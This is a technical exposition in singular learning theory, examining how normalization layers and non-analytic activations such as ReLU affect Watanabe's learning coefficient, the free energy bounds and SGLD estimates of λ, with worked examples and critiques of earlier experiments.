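Layer normalization takes a vector of activations, subtracts their mean μ and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMS normalization leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With ε > 0, the quantity under the root is always at least ε, so both operations are analytic. With ε = 0, layer normalization is 0/0 when all the entries are equal, and RMS normalization is 0/0 when they are all zero.

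The one-dimensional version is x/√(x² + ε). It is analytic on the whole real line, but at the imaginary points x = ±i√ε the root vanishes. A Taylor series converges only as far as the nearest such point, so at x = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁵ it converges only for |x| below about 0.003. By x = 0.01 the function has already reached 0.95. At any coarser scale it looks like a step from −1 to 1. (At an ordinary activation of size 1, the nearest bad point is about 1 away and the function is tame.)

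The steepness can multiply from layer to layer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) bounds the amplification over L layers by (1 + 1/√ε)^L. The bound does not depend on prompt length, but it is about 10³⁰ for 12 layers.

A function can therefore be analytic while the features that determine its limit are far too small to matter. Normalize a single number a and multiply by b, so that the output is b·a/√(a² + ε), with a zero target and a uniform prior on the unit square. Near the corner, K is about a²b²/ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as in the a²b² example. Writing t for the threshold on K, since ε is taken, the volume is

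V(t) ≈ √t · (1 + √ε · log(2/√t)).

With ε = 10⁻⁵, the logarithmic term does not reach 1 until t falls to about 10⁻²⁷⁴. Watanabe's formula is correct here, but no learner will ever have enough data to detect that m = 2.

### Rescaling and the optimal set

Normalization also adds symmetries. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) shows that if a weight matrix W feeds directly into a layer normalization, multiplying W by a positive number or adding the same row vector to every row of W leaves the output unchanged. The scaling symmetry requires ε = 0, but the shift symmetry is exact for any ε because the layer subtracts the mean.

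*Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) contains an example small enough to work out W0 in full. One input x feeds two hidden units with values θ₁x and θ₂x, layer normalization acts on the pair, and θ₃ and θ₄ are the output weights. The hidden values differ from their mean by ±x(θ₁ − θ₂)/2. With the gains fixed at 1, the biases at 0 and ε = 0, the normalized values are s and −s, where s is the sign of x(θ₁ − θ₂), so the output is (θ₃ − θ₄)s.

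If the target is the sign of x, every setting with θ₁ > θ₂ and θ₃ − θ₄ = 1 is optimal, and so is every setting with θ₁ < θ₂ and θ₃ − θ₄ = −1. The optimal set has three dimensions out of four, and λ = 1/2, compared with 2 for a regular model. But K is not continuous, so it is not analytic. With θ₃ − θ₄ = 1 and noise variance 1/2, it jumps from 0 to 4 as θ₁ − θ₂ goes from positive to negative.

With ε = 10⁻⁵ and the target x/√(x² + ε), given by θ₁ − θ₂ = 2 and θ₃ − θ₄ = 1, K becomes analytic. But the size of θ₁ − θ₂ now matters because it sets the width of the step, so the optimal set shrinks to two dimensions and λ doubles to 1. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, halving θ₁ − θ₂ gives K ≈ 0.0004. A learner with well under 2,000 data points can therefore hardly distinguish the two functions, and it behaves as if λ were still 1/2.

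In a wide layer the variance is rarely close to zero, so the rescaling is even harder to detect. Multiplying W by c has the same effect as replacing ε with ε/c². If σ² is about 1, even a very large c changes the output by only five parts in a million. K is then of the order of 10⁻¹¹, which would take tens of billions of data points to detect. The optimal set therefore lies in a long, almost flat valley that leads away from the origin. At ε = 0 the valley is exactly flat and has no end, which conflicts with the assumption that W is compact.

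Curvature is misleading along such a valley because it depends on the scale of the weights. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) proves that if rescaling leaves the loss exactly unchanged, the Hessian at cw is the Hessian at w divided by c², so a large enough c makes a minimum look arbitrarily flat. The local learning coefficient is the same at w and cw, because multiplying by c is a smooth change of coordinates.

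A real transformer does not have all of these symmetries. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) calls exact scale invariance a strong idealization and says that biases, weight decay, residual connections and the last unnormalized layer break it. A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, so rescaling one matrix changes that layer's share of the sum. If every layer normalizes what it reads from this running sum, and there are no biases, the only such symmetry left is rescaling the embeddings and all the matrices that write to the sum by a single common factor.

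The centering step also affects the matrix after the normalization. The entries of a centered vector add up to zero, so adding the same constant to every entry in a row of that matrix doesn't change the output. Chun (2026), in *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, proves that this lowers the matrix's learning coefficient by half the number of its outputs, while RMS normalization doesn't lower it. The proof covers a single linear layer with squared loss, and Chun conjectures the same for each layer of a deep network. For a layer that reads 4,096 activations, the reduction is only 1/4,096 of the matrix's coefficient.

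### Batch normalization

Batch normalization computes the mean and variance of each unit across the examples in a training batch. With ε > 0 it is still analytic in the weights, but it makes the output for one example depend on the other examples in the batch. For instance, in a batch of two with ε = 0, a unit's normalized value is +1 for the example with the larger activation and −1 for the other. As a result, the probability of the labels is no longer a product of terms that each involve a single example, and L_n is no longer an average of independent terms.

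One can restore the product in a few ways, each of which changes the model. One way is to count each batch as a single data point. The batches can then be independent, but n becomes the number of batches. Another is to use the test-time form of the network, which holds the stored means and variances fixed and so treats each example separately. *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning* (2018) notes that this form differs from the one used in training. A third is to normalize with the mean and variance over the whole data distribution, which Ba and colleagues observe is just a different parameterization of the original network. Layer normalization needs none of these changes because it uses one example at a time.

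### An analytic activation is not enough

All of this concerns one input at a time, whereas K is an average over inputs, and an average of analytic functions need not be analytic. The tanh unit with Gaussian inputs, which fails Watanabe's moment condition, shows what can go wrong. Let the model predict tanh(wx) with noise variance 1/2, let x be standard normal, and let the target be zero, so that K(w) is the mean of tanh²(wx). The Taylor series of the squared tangent is

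tanh²(z) = z² − (2/3)z⁴ + (17/45)z⁶ − (62/315)z⁸ + …

and it converges for |z| < π/2. To get the series of K, put z = wx and replace each power of x by its mean. For a standard normal, the means of x², x⁴, x⁶ and x⁸ are 1, 3, 15 and 105, and they keep growing factorially. The result is

w² − 2w⁴ + 5.7w⁶ − 20.7w⁸ + 92.1w¹⁰ − …

The coefficients of tanh² shrink only geometrically, too slowly to offset factorial growth. Each coefficient of K is larger than the one before by a factor that increases without limit, so the series diverges for every w except 0. K is still infinitely differentiable, because the derivatives of tanh² are bounded and every moment of a Gaussian is finite. But it is not analytic at the optimum, w = 0, though it is analytic everywhere else.

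This failure comes from the poles of tanh, as did the failure of the moment condition. SiLU has poles at ±iπ and fails in the same way. GELU looks almost the same as SiLU on a plot but has no poles. For a single GELU unit with Gaussian inputs, the series of K converges for |w| below 1/√2, so K is analytic there.

Bounded inputs again remove the problem. If no input is larger than B in size, the tanh series converges for |w| < π/(2B). More generally, Muta and Imaizumi prove that the expected loss is analytic if the data lie in a compact set and the loss is analytic in data and weights together on a neighborhood of it. Pixel values are bounded, and the output of a normalization layer is bounded for any fixed gains and biases.

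The condition is easier still to meet for text. Urdshals and colleagues assume finitely many possible data points, which holds for token sequences of limited length. For each data point, the weights can be extended a small distance into the complex numbers. Because there are finitely many data points and W is compact, a single extension works for all of them. A dense transformer with GELU or SiLU, ε > 0 and softmax outputs therefore satisfies the analyticity condition as written, as long as its weights stay in a compact set.

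### Watanabe's relaxation

The theory may still hold where K is not analytic. Watanabe remarks in the 2022 review of algebraic geometry and Bayesian statistics that the same results follow if K = K₁·K₂, where K₁ is analytic and K₂ is positive. On a compact W, a continuous positive K₂ lies between two positive constants, so K lies between two positive multiples of K₁. The volume of the region where K is small therefore has the same λ and m as the corresponding volume for K₁.

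For the tanh unit, K(w) = w²·K₂(w), where K₂(w) is the mean of tanh²(wx)/w². K₂ equals 1 at w = 0 and falls to about 0.39 at w = ±1. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1], V(t) therefore lies between √t and 1.6√t for small t, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

The noise half of the proof works here too. The log density ratio is tanh(wx)·(tanh(wx) − 2y), and dividing it by w gives a function that is continuous at w = 0 and never larger than |x|(1 + 2|y|). All moments of this function are finite, so the central limit theorem applies without assuming analyticity.

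This one-parameter model is regular, so classical statistics gives the same λ. Adding an output weight b makes it singular. The prediction becomes b·tanh(wx) and K = b²w²·K₂(w), which is the a²b² example times a positive function, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For a wider tanh network with Gaussian inputs, we would have to find such a factorization, and it isn't obvious what K₁ should be.

The relaxation cannot help when weights are rounded. K is then zero on a whole cell, so K₁ would also have to be zero on that cell. But an analytic function that is zero on a region of positive volume is zero everywhere.

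## What changes when the activation is ReLU

For a given input, a ReLU network's output has a kink at weights where a unit switches on or off, but λ depends only on K, which is an average over inputs. In some small models the averaging smooths the kink enough to leave λ unchanged. In others λ changes, sometimes to 0.

The examples below use noise variance 1/2, so K is the mean squared difference between the model's output and the target's. Each prior is uniform on the stated interval.

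### A kink that averaging smooths

Murfet and colleagues give a minimal ReLU network whose K is not analytic. The model predicts ReLU(x − b) with a single parameter b, the target is ReLU(x), and x is uniform on [−N, N].

Take b between 0 and N. For inputs above b the two outputs differ by b, for inputs between 0 and b they differ by x, and below 0 both are zero. The squared differences integrate to b²(N − b) + b³/3. Negative b works similarly, and up to a constant factor of 1/(2N) the result is

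K(b) = b²N − (2/3)b³ for 0 ≤ b ≤ N,

K(b) = b²N − (1/3)b³ for −N ≤ b ≤ 0.

At b = 0 the two formulas agree in value, slope and second derivative, but their third derivatives are −4 and −2. So K has two continuous derivatives but not three. The loss on a single positive input x has a kink at b = x. The average is smoother than its terms because the kink is in a different place for each input.

With the constant restored, K(b) factors as b²·K₂(b), where K₂(b) is (N − 2b/3)/(2N) for b ≥ 0 and (N − b/3)/(2N) for b < 0. K₂ is continuous and stays between 1/6 and 2/3, so Watanabe's relaxation for products applies, and K has the same λ = 1/2 and m = 1 as b².

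The kink does leave a trace in the volume, which for small t is

V(t) ≈ √(2t)/N + t/(6N²).

An analytic K with an ordinary quadratic minimum would have no term in t, because the corrections on the two sides of the minimum would cancel. The term in t appears in the zeta function as an extra pole at −1. The largest pole is still at −1/2, so λ and m are unchanged.

### A unit that switches off

Now drop the input. The model predicts ReLU(b), the target is 0, and b lies between −1 and 1. Then K = b² for positive b and K = 0 for all the rest, so

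V(t) = ½ + ½√t.

Parameters with half of the prior probability predict perfectly, so this volume doesn't shrink to zero and its exponent is 0. As a result, F_n − nL_n(w0) tends to log 2 instead of growing like log n, and the generalization error falls faster than 1/n.

The zeta function gives a different answer. K^z is zero wherever K is zero, so

ζ(z) = ½ ∫ b^(2z) db = 1/(2(2z + 1)), with b running from 0 to 1,

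which has its pole at −1/2. The integral ignores exactly the part of the prior that determines the free energy. Watanabe's two definitions of λ therefore disagree here: the zeta function gives 1/2 and the volume gives 0, and the free energy follows the volume. They can agree only if the optimal set has prior probability zero, as it always does when K is analytic and not zero everywhere.

If GELU replaces ReLU, the half-line of optima disappears. GELU(b) is about b/2 near zero, so V(t) ≈ 2√t and λ = 1/2. But K never exceeds 0.029 for negative b, so with far fewer than 35 data points the whole negative half is still effectively optimal. The sharper function GELU(τb)/τ raises that number to 35τ² and leaves λ at 1/2. Murfet and colleagues compared ReLU with a SiLU at τ = 100, for which the corresponding number in this model is about 130,000. Their experiments had n = 1,000.

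A ReLU unit can also be inactive on every input when the input varies. Suppose the model predicts ReLU(wx + b), with x uniform on [−1, 1], the target 0, and both parameters between −1 and 1. The unit is inactive on every input when b < −|w|, and this region covers a quarter of the parameter square. So λ = 0 again, and F_n − nL_n(w0) tends to log 4. With GELU, the only optimum is w = b = 0, the model is regular, and λ = 1.

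### Flatness of infinite order

Smoothness alone is no protection. Suppose the model predicts exp(−1/(2w²)), set to 0 at w = 0, and the target is 0. Then K = exp(−1/w²), which is infinitely differentiable, with every derivative equal to zero at the optimum. K is below t when |w| < 1/√log(1/t), so for w between −1 and 1

V(t) = 1/√log(1/t).

In this example, the prior volume of the parameters whose loss is within t of the minimum shrinks more slowly than any power of t, and F_n − nL_n(w0) grows like ½ log log n. Near z = 0 the zeta function behaves like 1 − √(πz). The square root prevents a meromorphic continuation, so there is no pole to give the learning coefficient λ.

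| Prediction and target | V(t) for small t | Zeta function | F_n − nL_n(w0), leading term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − b), target ReLU(x) | √(2t)/N | Pole at −1/2 | ½ log n |
| ReLU(b), target 0 | ½ + ½√t | Pole at −1/2 | log 2 |
| GELU(b), target 0 | 2√t | Pole at −1/2 | ½ log n |
| exp(−1/(2w²)), target 0 | 1/√log(1/t) | Branch point at 0 | ½ log log n |

A continuous piecewise polynomial K cannot be this flat. Łojasiewicz's inequality implies that, on a compact set, such a K is at least a positive constant times some power of the distance to W0. K can still be zero on a whole region, as with ReLU(b), because the distance to W0 is zero there.

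Whether K is piecewise polynomial also depends on the inputs. Suppose the model predicts ReLU(wx − 1), with standard normal x and target 0. The unit is active only when wx exceeds 1, which for small w has probability below exp(−1/(2w²)). K is then about 2|w|⁵ times the normal density at 1/w and is flat to infinite order at w = 0, so the free energy again grows like ½ log log n. A single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs therefore produces the pathological function. If |x| were at most B, the unit would be inactive for |w| < 1/B.

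### Power laws without analyticity

For piecewise analytic losses, the first half of Watanabe's proof often needs little change. Suppose finitely many analytic boundaries cut W into pieces, and on each piece K agrees with a function that stays analytic slightly beyond the edge. Each piece can then be treated as its own parameter space. V is the sum of the corresponding volumes on the pieces, and its leading exponent is the smallest of theirs. A piece on which K is zero adds a constant to V.

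ReLU networks don't always have such tidy pieces. For the unit ReLU(wx + b) with target 0, the loss in the region |b| < w is

K = (w + b)³/(6w).

At the corner w = b = 0 this is 0/0, and no analytic function extends it past that point.

A larger class of functions allows for the corner. A function is *globally subanalytic* if its graph can be defined using polynomials, analytic functions restricted to closed boxes, and ordinary logical operations. The class includes piecewise polynomials and quotients like the one above. Cluckers and Miller (2009), in *Stability under integration of sums of products of real globally subanalytic functions*, show that integrating such functions over some of their variables always gives a finite sum of products of subanalytic functions and logarithms of subanalytic functions. They credit Comte, Lion and Rolin with the earlier result for volumes.

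V(t) is a volume of just this kind, because the sets where K < t form a subanalytic family indexed by t. Near zero, a subanalytic function of one variable is a convergent series in a fractional power of t. The leading term of V is therefore

c · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m−1),

where λ is rational and m is a positive integer. This is the conclusion that Watanabe gets from Hironaka's theorem, except that λ may now be 0. In place of a resolution, Cluckers and Miller cut the space into finitely many cells. On each cell the function is a sum of simple terms, each a product of fractional powers, whole powers of logarithms and a factor that stays away from zero.

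The zeta function also behaves. If M is the largest value of K, then integrating by parts gives

ζ(z) = M^z − z ∫ t^(z−1) V(t) dt, with t running from 0 to M,

so ζ is essentially the Mellin transform of V. Cluckers, Comte and colleagues (2023), in *Mellin transforms of power-constructible functions*, prove that the Mellin transforms of a class containing V extend to meromorphic functions on the whole complex plane. For subanalytic K this gives the continuation that Watanabe states for piecewise analytic losses.

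We still need to check that a ReLU network's K is subanalytic. We assume that W is compact, that the inputs have an analytic density on a box, and that the target is another ReLU network. For fixed weights, the inputs that produce a given on-off pattern in both networks form a polytope, and both outputs are linear on it. We can cut each polytope into simplices, whose corners solve linear equations with coefficients that are polynomials in the weights. The integral of an analytic function over a simplex depends analytically on the corners, so K is subanalytic and the power law holds at any depth. The argument is easier when there are only finitely many possible inputs, because K is then a finite sum of piecewise polynomials.

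The argument does not cover Gaussian inputs, and it cannot be extended to them because the unit ReLU(wx − 1) is a counterexample. Averaging a ReLU unit over a Gaussian produces the error function, which Cluckers and colleagues use as their example of an integral that does not belong to the same class of functions as its integrand. They add that no known general framework of tame functions contains all integrals of this type.

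### An upper bound for deep networks

A power law for V describes the geometry, and a free energy theorem also has to deal with the sample. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, get half of the way with a short argument. By Jensen's inequality,

E(F_n) ≤ nL(w0) − log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

The right-hand side contains no noise. The bound requires only independent data from one distribution, not a central limit theorem or analyticity. Restricting the integral to a smaller set can only make the bound larger, so we can choose any convenient set.

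In their setting, the target is itself a ReLU network plus Gaussian noise. The learner has at least as many layers as the target, and each layer is at least as wide as its counterpart. Any extra layers are at least as wide as the target's last hidden layer. The prior density must be positive on the chosen set, and the inputs must have a finite mean square.

The chosen set consists of parameters for which part of the larger network approximately copies the target. Each weight and bias in the copy may differ from the target's by up to 1/√n, which keeps K below a constant times 1/n. The spare units have negative incoming weights and negative biases. Since the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, the total input to a spare unit beyond the first hidden layer is always negative, so the unit outputs zero. Its outgoing weights have no effect, so all of its parameters can range over intervals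 that do not shrink with n.

Spare layers need a different construction, in which the weights within the copy stay close to the identity matrix and the biases are positive. Those units therefore always stay active, and the layer acts as a linear map. The final layer reverses the effect of the spare layers, so again none of their own parameters has to take an exact value.

Only the parameters of the copy cost anything, and each contributes a factor of 1/√n to the volume. If the inputs are bounded or non-negative, the result is

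E(F_n) ≤ nL(w0) + (p/2) log n + C,

where p is the number of parameters in the data-generating network. (The paper attaches the words "half the number of parameters" to its other formula, but they fit this one.) The depth and width of the learner affect only the constant C.

For example, a target with two inputs in a square, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, so the coefficient of log n is at most 6.5. A learner with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has 4,001 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 2,000.5.

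When the inputs are unbounded and can be negative, spare units in the first hidden layer may be active whatever their weights are, so Nagayasu and Watanabe require the outgoing weights of those units to be within 1/√n of zero. In the example, this adds 997/2 to the bound, raising it to 505.

For Gaussian inputs, the same method gives a tighter bound. If each spare unit has a bias between −2 and −1 and an incoming weight vector no longer than 1/√(2 log n), it fires with probability at most 1/n. With two inputs, this restriction adds log log n per unit to the bound, and the coefficient of log n returns to 6.5. The bound is still not very informative at realistic sample sizes, because for n = 1,000,000 the 997 spare units add about 2,600 to it, while 6.5 log n is only about 90.

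The bound is not tight even for bounded inputs, because it does not account for the rescaling symmetry of the target's three hidden units, which lowers the coefficient from 6.5 to 5.

Nagayasu and Watanabe say that if the generalization error has an asymptotic expansion, it is at most λ/n to leading order, where λ here is their bound. A weaker result holds without that assumption. The expected errors at sample sizes 0 to n − 1 add up to exactly E(F_n) − nL(w0), so their sum is at most (p/2) log n + C. The error can exceed λ/n at some sample sizes, but it cannot stay above any larger multiple of 1/n forever.

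Jensen's inequality also combines with the power law for V. For any ReLU network that meets the subanalytic conditions,

E(F_n) ≤ nL(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + C,

with λ and m taken from the volume. So one direction of Watanabe's free energy formula holds, on average over samples, with no condition on the noise.

### Values for one hidden layer

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) derives a formula for λ itself in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Aoyagi divides the input space into regions on which the network is linear. On each region, the squared error is comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the linear map's coefficients, so the problem reduces to linear networks, for which λ is known. Aoyagi first deletes every unit that is inactive on all inputs, both at the optimum and near it. The remaining units form groups, and adding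 up the linear-network value of λ for each group gives λ for the whole network.

In the example with three hidden units, each unit forms its own group. A linear network with one output, one hidden unit and three inputs (the two original inputs and a constant for the bias) has λ = 3/2. The three groups therefore contribute 9/2, and the output bias, which Aoyagi's model omits, adds 1/2. The total is 5, which matches the count above.

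The formula runs into trouble where several units share a kink. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], let the target be ReLU(x), and let two units each supply half of it. If their kinks move apart to −δ and δ, the prediction is

½ ReLU(x + δ) + ½ ReLU(x − δ).

This equals ReLU(x) except between the two kinks, where the error is ½(δ − |x|), so K = δ³/12. When all six weights and biases vary, K is comparable to u² + v² + |δ|³, where u and v are the errors in slope and intercept to the right of both kinks. The local learning coefficient is therefore ½ + ½ + ⅓ = 4/3. Treating the pair as one group of rank 1 gives 1, and treating it as two groups gives 2. Neither calculation includes the interval between the kinks, which has zero width at the optimum but positive width nearby.

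The global coefficient in this example is still 1, because the network can compute the whole function with one unit while the other is off. The discrepancy could matter for a local learning coefficient at a trained network with overlapping units.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, bounds λ for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation. The bounds cover SiLU but not ReLU, for which Kurumadani refers to Aoyagi. For comparison, the bound is about 5.9 for a SiLU network with one input, 128 hidden units without biases, and a zero target. This setup matches Vaintrob's tanh example except for the activation and the bounded inputs. Kurumadani reports that with one input the formula matches the known exact values.

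With ReLU the same network computes one linear function for positive x and another for negative x. It has only two slopes to get right, so λ is at most 1. (Strictly it is 1/2, because if all the incoming weights have the same sign, one slope is automatically zero. But that configuration occupies 2^(−127) of a symmetric prior and would take more than 10^70 data points to dominate.)

Making SiLU sharper does not close this gap. The function x/(1 + e^(−τx)) equals SiLU(τx)/τ, so changing τ is equivalent to rescaling the weights. The bound therefore stays at 5.9 for every τ, even though the network converges to a ReLU network as τ grows.

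### The noise near a kink

The kinks in individual examples cause difficulty in the lower bound on F_n, because its proof has to divide the log ratio f by the square root of K.

In the earlier example, the model is ReLU(x − b), the target is ReLU(x), and D is the difference between their outputs. Then f = D² − 2Dη, where η is the observation noise, and the proof has to divide D by b. When |b| is smaller than |x|, D/b is exactly −1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. But this threshold depends on x, and no neighborhood of b = 0 is small enough for every x. Therefore f is not an analytic function of b with values in L²(q).

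The division works all the same. D/b is never larger than 1 in size, and it differs from its limit only for inputs with |x| < |b|. The mean squared distance from the limit is

|b|/(6N),

which goes to zero with b. So the quotient converges in mean square, and the noise term has a proper limit at the optimum. Statisticians call this property differentiability in quadratic mean. Lucien Le Cam's theory of regular models uses it in place of ordinary derivatives, and F_n = nL_n(w0) + ½ log n + O_p(1) holds here despite the kink.

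Mean-square convergence can fail in singular ReLU models. For the two units with kinks at −δ and δ, D is a small triangular bump of width 2δ. Dividing D by √K gives a bump that has mean square 1 for every δ and gets taller and narrower as δ shrinks. Bumps of very different widths are almost uncorrelated, so D/√K has no mean-square limit as δ → 0. The noise is of order one at each fixed δ, but its maximum over all δ grows slowly with n, roughly like √(log log n).

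If δ is the only free parameter, the leading term of F_n is still ⅓ log n, as expected from the volume. The posterior concentrates where δ is about n^(−1/3), and bumps of that width still contain around n^(2/3) examples, enough for the central limit theorem to apply at that scale. The formula still holds, even though the step in Watanabe's proof that makes the noise well defined on W0 fails.

A general proof would depend on how large the noise ξ_n can get. Suppose ξ_n never exceeds R in size. Since √(nK)·R is at most nK/2 + R²/2, the noise can lower F_n by at most about R²/2 plus a constant. If R stays bounded, the free energy formula holds in full. If R grows like √(log log n), the coefficient λ is still correct, but the (m−1) log log n term may not be. Standard bounds for families with finitely many parameters typically allow R to grow like √(log n), which could change the coefficient of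 log n itself.

A proof for ReLU networks in general would therefore need a sharper estimate of the noise close to W0. The cell decompositions of Cluckers and Miller might reduce the problem to finitely many standard shapes like the triangular bump. One would have to apply them to the log ratio as a function of both the input and the weights, because K alone gives no information about where each example has its kink. Proving the law E(G_n) = λ/n would take more than a bound on F_n, because the law depends on terms of order 1/n that such a bound does not control.

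## What measured learning coefficients show when conditions fail

The free energy theorem has no complete proof for ReLU networks, but researchers can still run an estimator of λ on them. They also run it on language models whose λ nobody can calculate. The meaning of the resulting number depends on what the estimator computes when Watanabe's conditions fail.

### The estimator

Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed the usual method in 2024. It needs only a trained parameter w*, the loss and some data.

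1. Starting from w*, take a noisy gradient step: w ← w − (h/2)·[nβ∇L_n(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √h·z. Here h is the step size, z is standard normal noise, and the gradient usually comes from a small batch of data.
2. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of steps and discard the early ones.
3. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract L_n(w*), and multiply by nβ.

This kind of sampling is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). With small steps and a long run, it visits weights in proportion to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²). An inverse temperature β below 1 lets the sampler reach higher losses than the ordinary posterior would, and γ sets the strength of the pull towards w*.

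To see why the result should be λ, suppose V(t) is proportional to t^λ. The excess loss t of a sampled parameter then has density proportional to t^(λ−1)·e^(−nβt), and its mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives λ.

This argument depends only on how V(t) behaves for t around 1/(nβ), so it doesn't require analyticity. If V is not an exact power law, the estimator gives roughly the slope of log V against log t at that scale. The table shows the estimates a perfect sampler would give for models from earlier sections, with noise variance 1/2, β = 1/log n, no pull, and K in place of the noisy K_n.

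| Prediction and target | λ from volume | Estimate at n = 1,000 | Estimate at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab, target 0 | 1/2 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| ReLU(x − b), target ReLU(x) | 1/2 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ReLU(b), target 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| GELU(b), target 0 | 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| exp(−1/(2w²)), target 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The estimator works well on the kinked models, and where the two definitions of λ disagree, its estimates agree with the volume definition. Among the models with nonzero λ, it converges most slowly for ab, which is analytic, because the logarithm in V flattens the slope.

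Real data add noise. Watanabe's paper on the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion shows that the average of nL_n over the tempered posterior is

nL_n(w0) + λ/β + U_n·√(λ/(2β)) + O_p(1),

where U_n is random with mean zero and β is a constant divided by log n. At a fixed β, λ/β would be no larger than the noise. With β = 1/log n it becomes λ log n, which eventually dominates. It does so slowly: for λ = 1/2 and n = 1,000, λ log n is 3.5 and the factor multiplying U_n is 1.3.

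The proof assumes the conditions of the free energy theorem and exact sampling from the whole posterior. SGLD samples only approximately, and from only part of the posterior. Urdshals and colleagues note that the convergence theorems for SGLD require long chains and shrinking step sizes, and that some of the theorems' technical conditions fail for some networks.

A single direction in which the loss has curvature c shows how the settings matter. Such a direction should add 1/2 to the estimate. With full gradients, it adds

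½ · nβc/(nβc + γ) · 1/(1 − hA/4), where A = nβc + γ.

A strong pull hides shallow directions, while a large step exaggerates steep ones and makes the chain diverge once hA reaches 4. The chain also needs about 2/(hA) steps to settle in each direction, so a step small enough for the steepest direction may be far too small for the shallow ones.

### ReLU against SiLU in 2020

Murfet and colleagues cite a comparison to support treating the kink as unimportant, but it used a different sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They collected 20,000 samples at each of five temperatures centered on β = 1/log 20,000, then fitted a line to the average of nL_n against 1/β. According to Watanabe's expansion, the slope is λ.

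The network was the one from the earlier rescaling example, with five hidden units and 21 parameters. Inputs were uniform on a square, the noise variance was 1 and n was 1,000. The target was a network of the same kind with three, four or five active units arranged symmetrically around the origin. The table also gives the ReLU count from the previous section, which is 3/2 for each unit the target needs plus 1/2 for the output bias.

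| Active units in target | ReLU estimate | SiLU estimate | λ for ReLU by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.522 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.539 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 8 |

The measured learning coefficients for ReLU and SiLU agree to within 0.004, but this is weak evidence because at τ = 100 the two functions never differ by more than 0.003, which is too small to detect with 1,000 noisy observations. In the infinite-data limit, the coefficients should differ because SiLU lacks ReLU's rescaling symmetry. With five active units, λ for SiLU is 10.5 if the Hessian at the optimum is nondegenerate.

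The estimates are also too low by a factor of ten or more. For five active units, the 16 directions that change the function do so independently to first order, so K is quadratic in them and λ is 8. Murfet and colleagues instead took the gap as a sign of extra degeneracy and concluded that K does not behave like a quadratic form near W0.

More likely, the sampler was nowhere near W0. The output bias alone contributes 1/2, so we would expect estimates of 0.52 to 0.56 from networks that predict little more than a constant. A rough calculation supports this. For the five-unit target, the best constant has an excess loss of about 0.07, which lowers the exponent of the tempered posterior by only about 7 at n = 1,000 and β ≈ 0.1.

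Fitting the target carries a much larger penalty, because the prior on each weight had a standard deviation of 50. Under that prior, a hidden unit has an 11% chance of being off on every input, but only about a 0.04% chance of having a slope as small as the target's. Having all five units at the right scale instead of off therefore lowers the log prior probability by about 28, before accounting for their directions and positions. If the units were mostly off, their kinks lay outside the data, and ReLU and SiLU had to give the same answer.

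The 2022 journal version has the same design, and its five-unit estimate is still less than a tenth of 8. In it, Murfet and colleagues add that they used three training sets and that the same procedure had recovered the true λ in a small reduced-rank regression, a linear model with a bottleneck.

The 2020 paper also measured learning coefficients from the slope of the generalization error G_n against 1/n. It fixed the early layers at their trained values and sampled only the last two. In one case these were linear layers with 3 × 3 weight matrices, and the slope was 9.7 with an R² of 0.97. But λ for those two layers is at most 4.5, since they affect the output only through the nine entries of their product. The fixed layers presumably added errors that also shrank with n. A good linear fit therefore doesn't show that the slope is λ.

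### Hessian rank in GELU and ReLU networks

Muta and Imaizumi first tested their theorem that the rank of the Hessian is at most 2λ on linear models whose λ they could calculate. At one optimum of a reduced-rank regression, for example, the Hessian has rank 12 and 2λ is 14. The difference comes from directions in which the loss grows as a power of distance higher than two.

For nonlinear networks they had to estimate λ. The networks had three inputs, one output and a target of zero. They had either one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units, or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. For each architecture they constructed five optimal settings of the weights. In the first, every unit in the last hidden layer has outgoing weight zero. In each later setting, one more of these units has zero incoming weights rather than zero outgoing weight. The other weights are random.

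The experiment used 1,024 Gaussian inputs and ran SGLD with β = 1/log 1,024 for 2,500 steps of size 3 × 10⁻⁴, discarding the first 750. With GELU, twice the estimated λ roughly bounded the number of large eigenvalues, with some fluctuations. With ReLU, the results did not clearly support the theorem.

The GELU result is encouraging but imprecise. The eigenvalues decay gradually, so the number that count as large depends on where the cutoff is set. The runs were also short. With a pull of strength 1, the samples are still spreading out along a direction with no curvature when the 2,500 steps end.

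The ReLU result says less than it seems to, because in four of the five settings the expected loss has no Hessian. Suppose that one unit has incoming weights δ near zero and outgoing weight p, and another has fixed incoming weights w and a small outgoing weight v. The loss then contains the term

2pv · E[ReLU(δ·x) ReLU(w·x)].

For a Hessian to exist, this term would have to be linear in δ, but ReLU(δ·x) = (δ·x)/2 + |δ·x|/2, and the absolute value isn't linear. The kink is exactly at the optimum, and averaging over inputs does not remove it. Standard software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero, so it would report these directions as flat.

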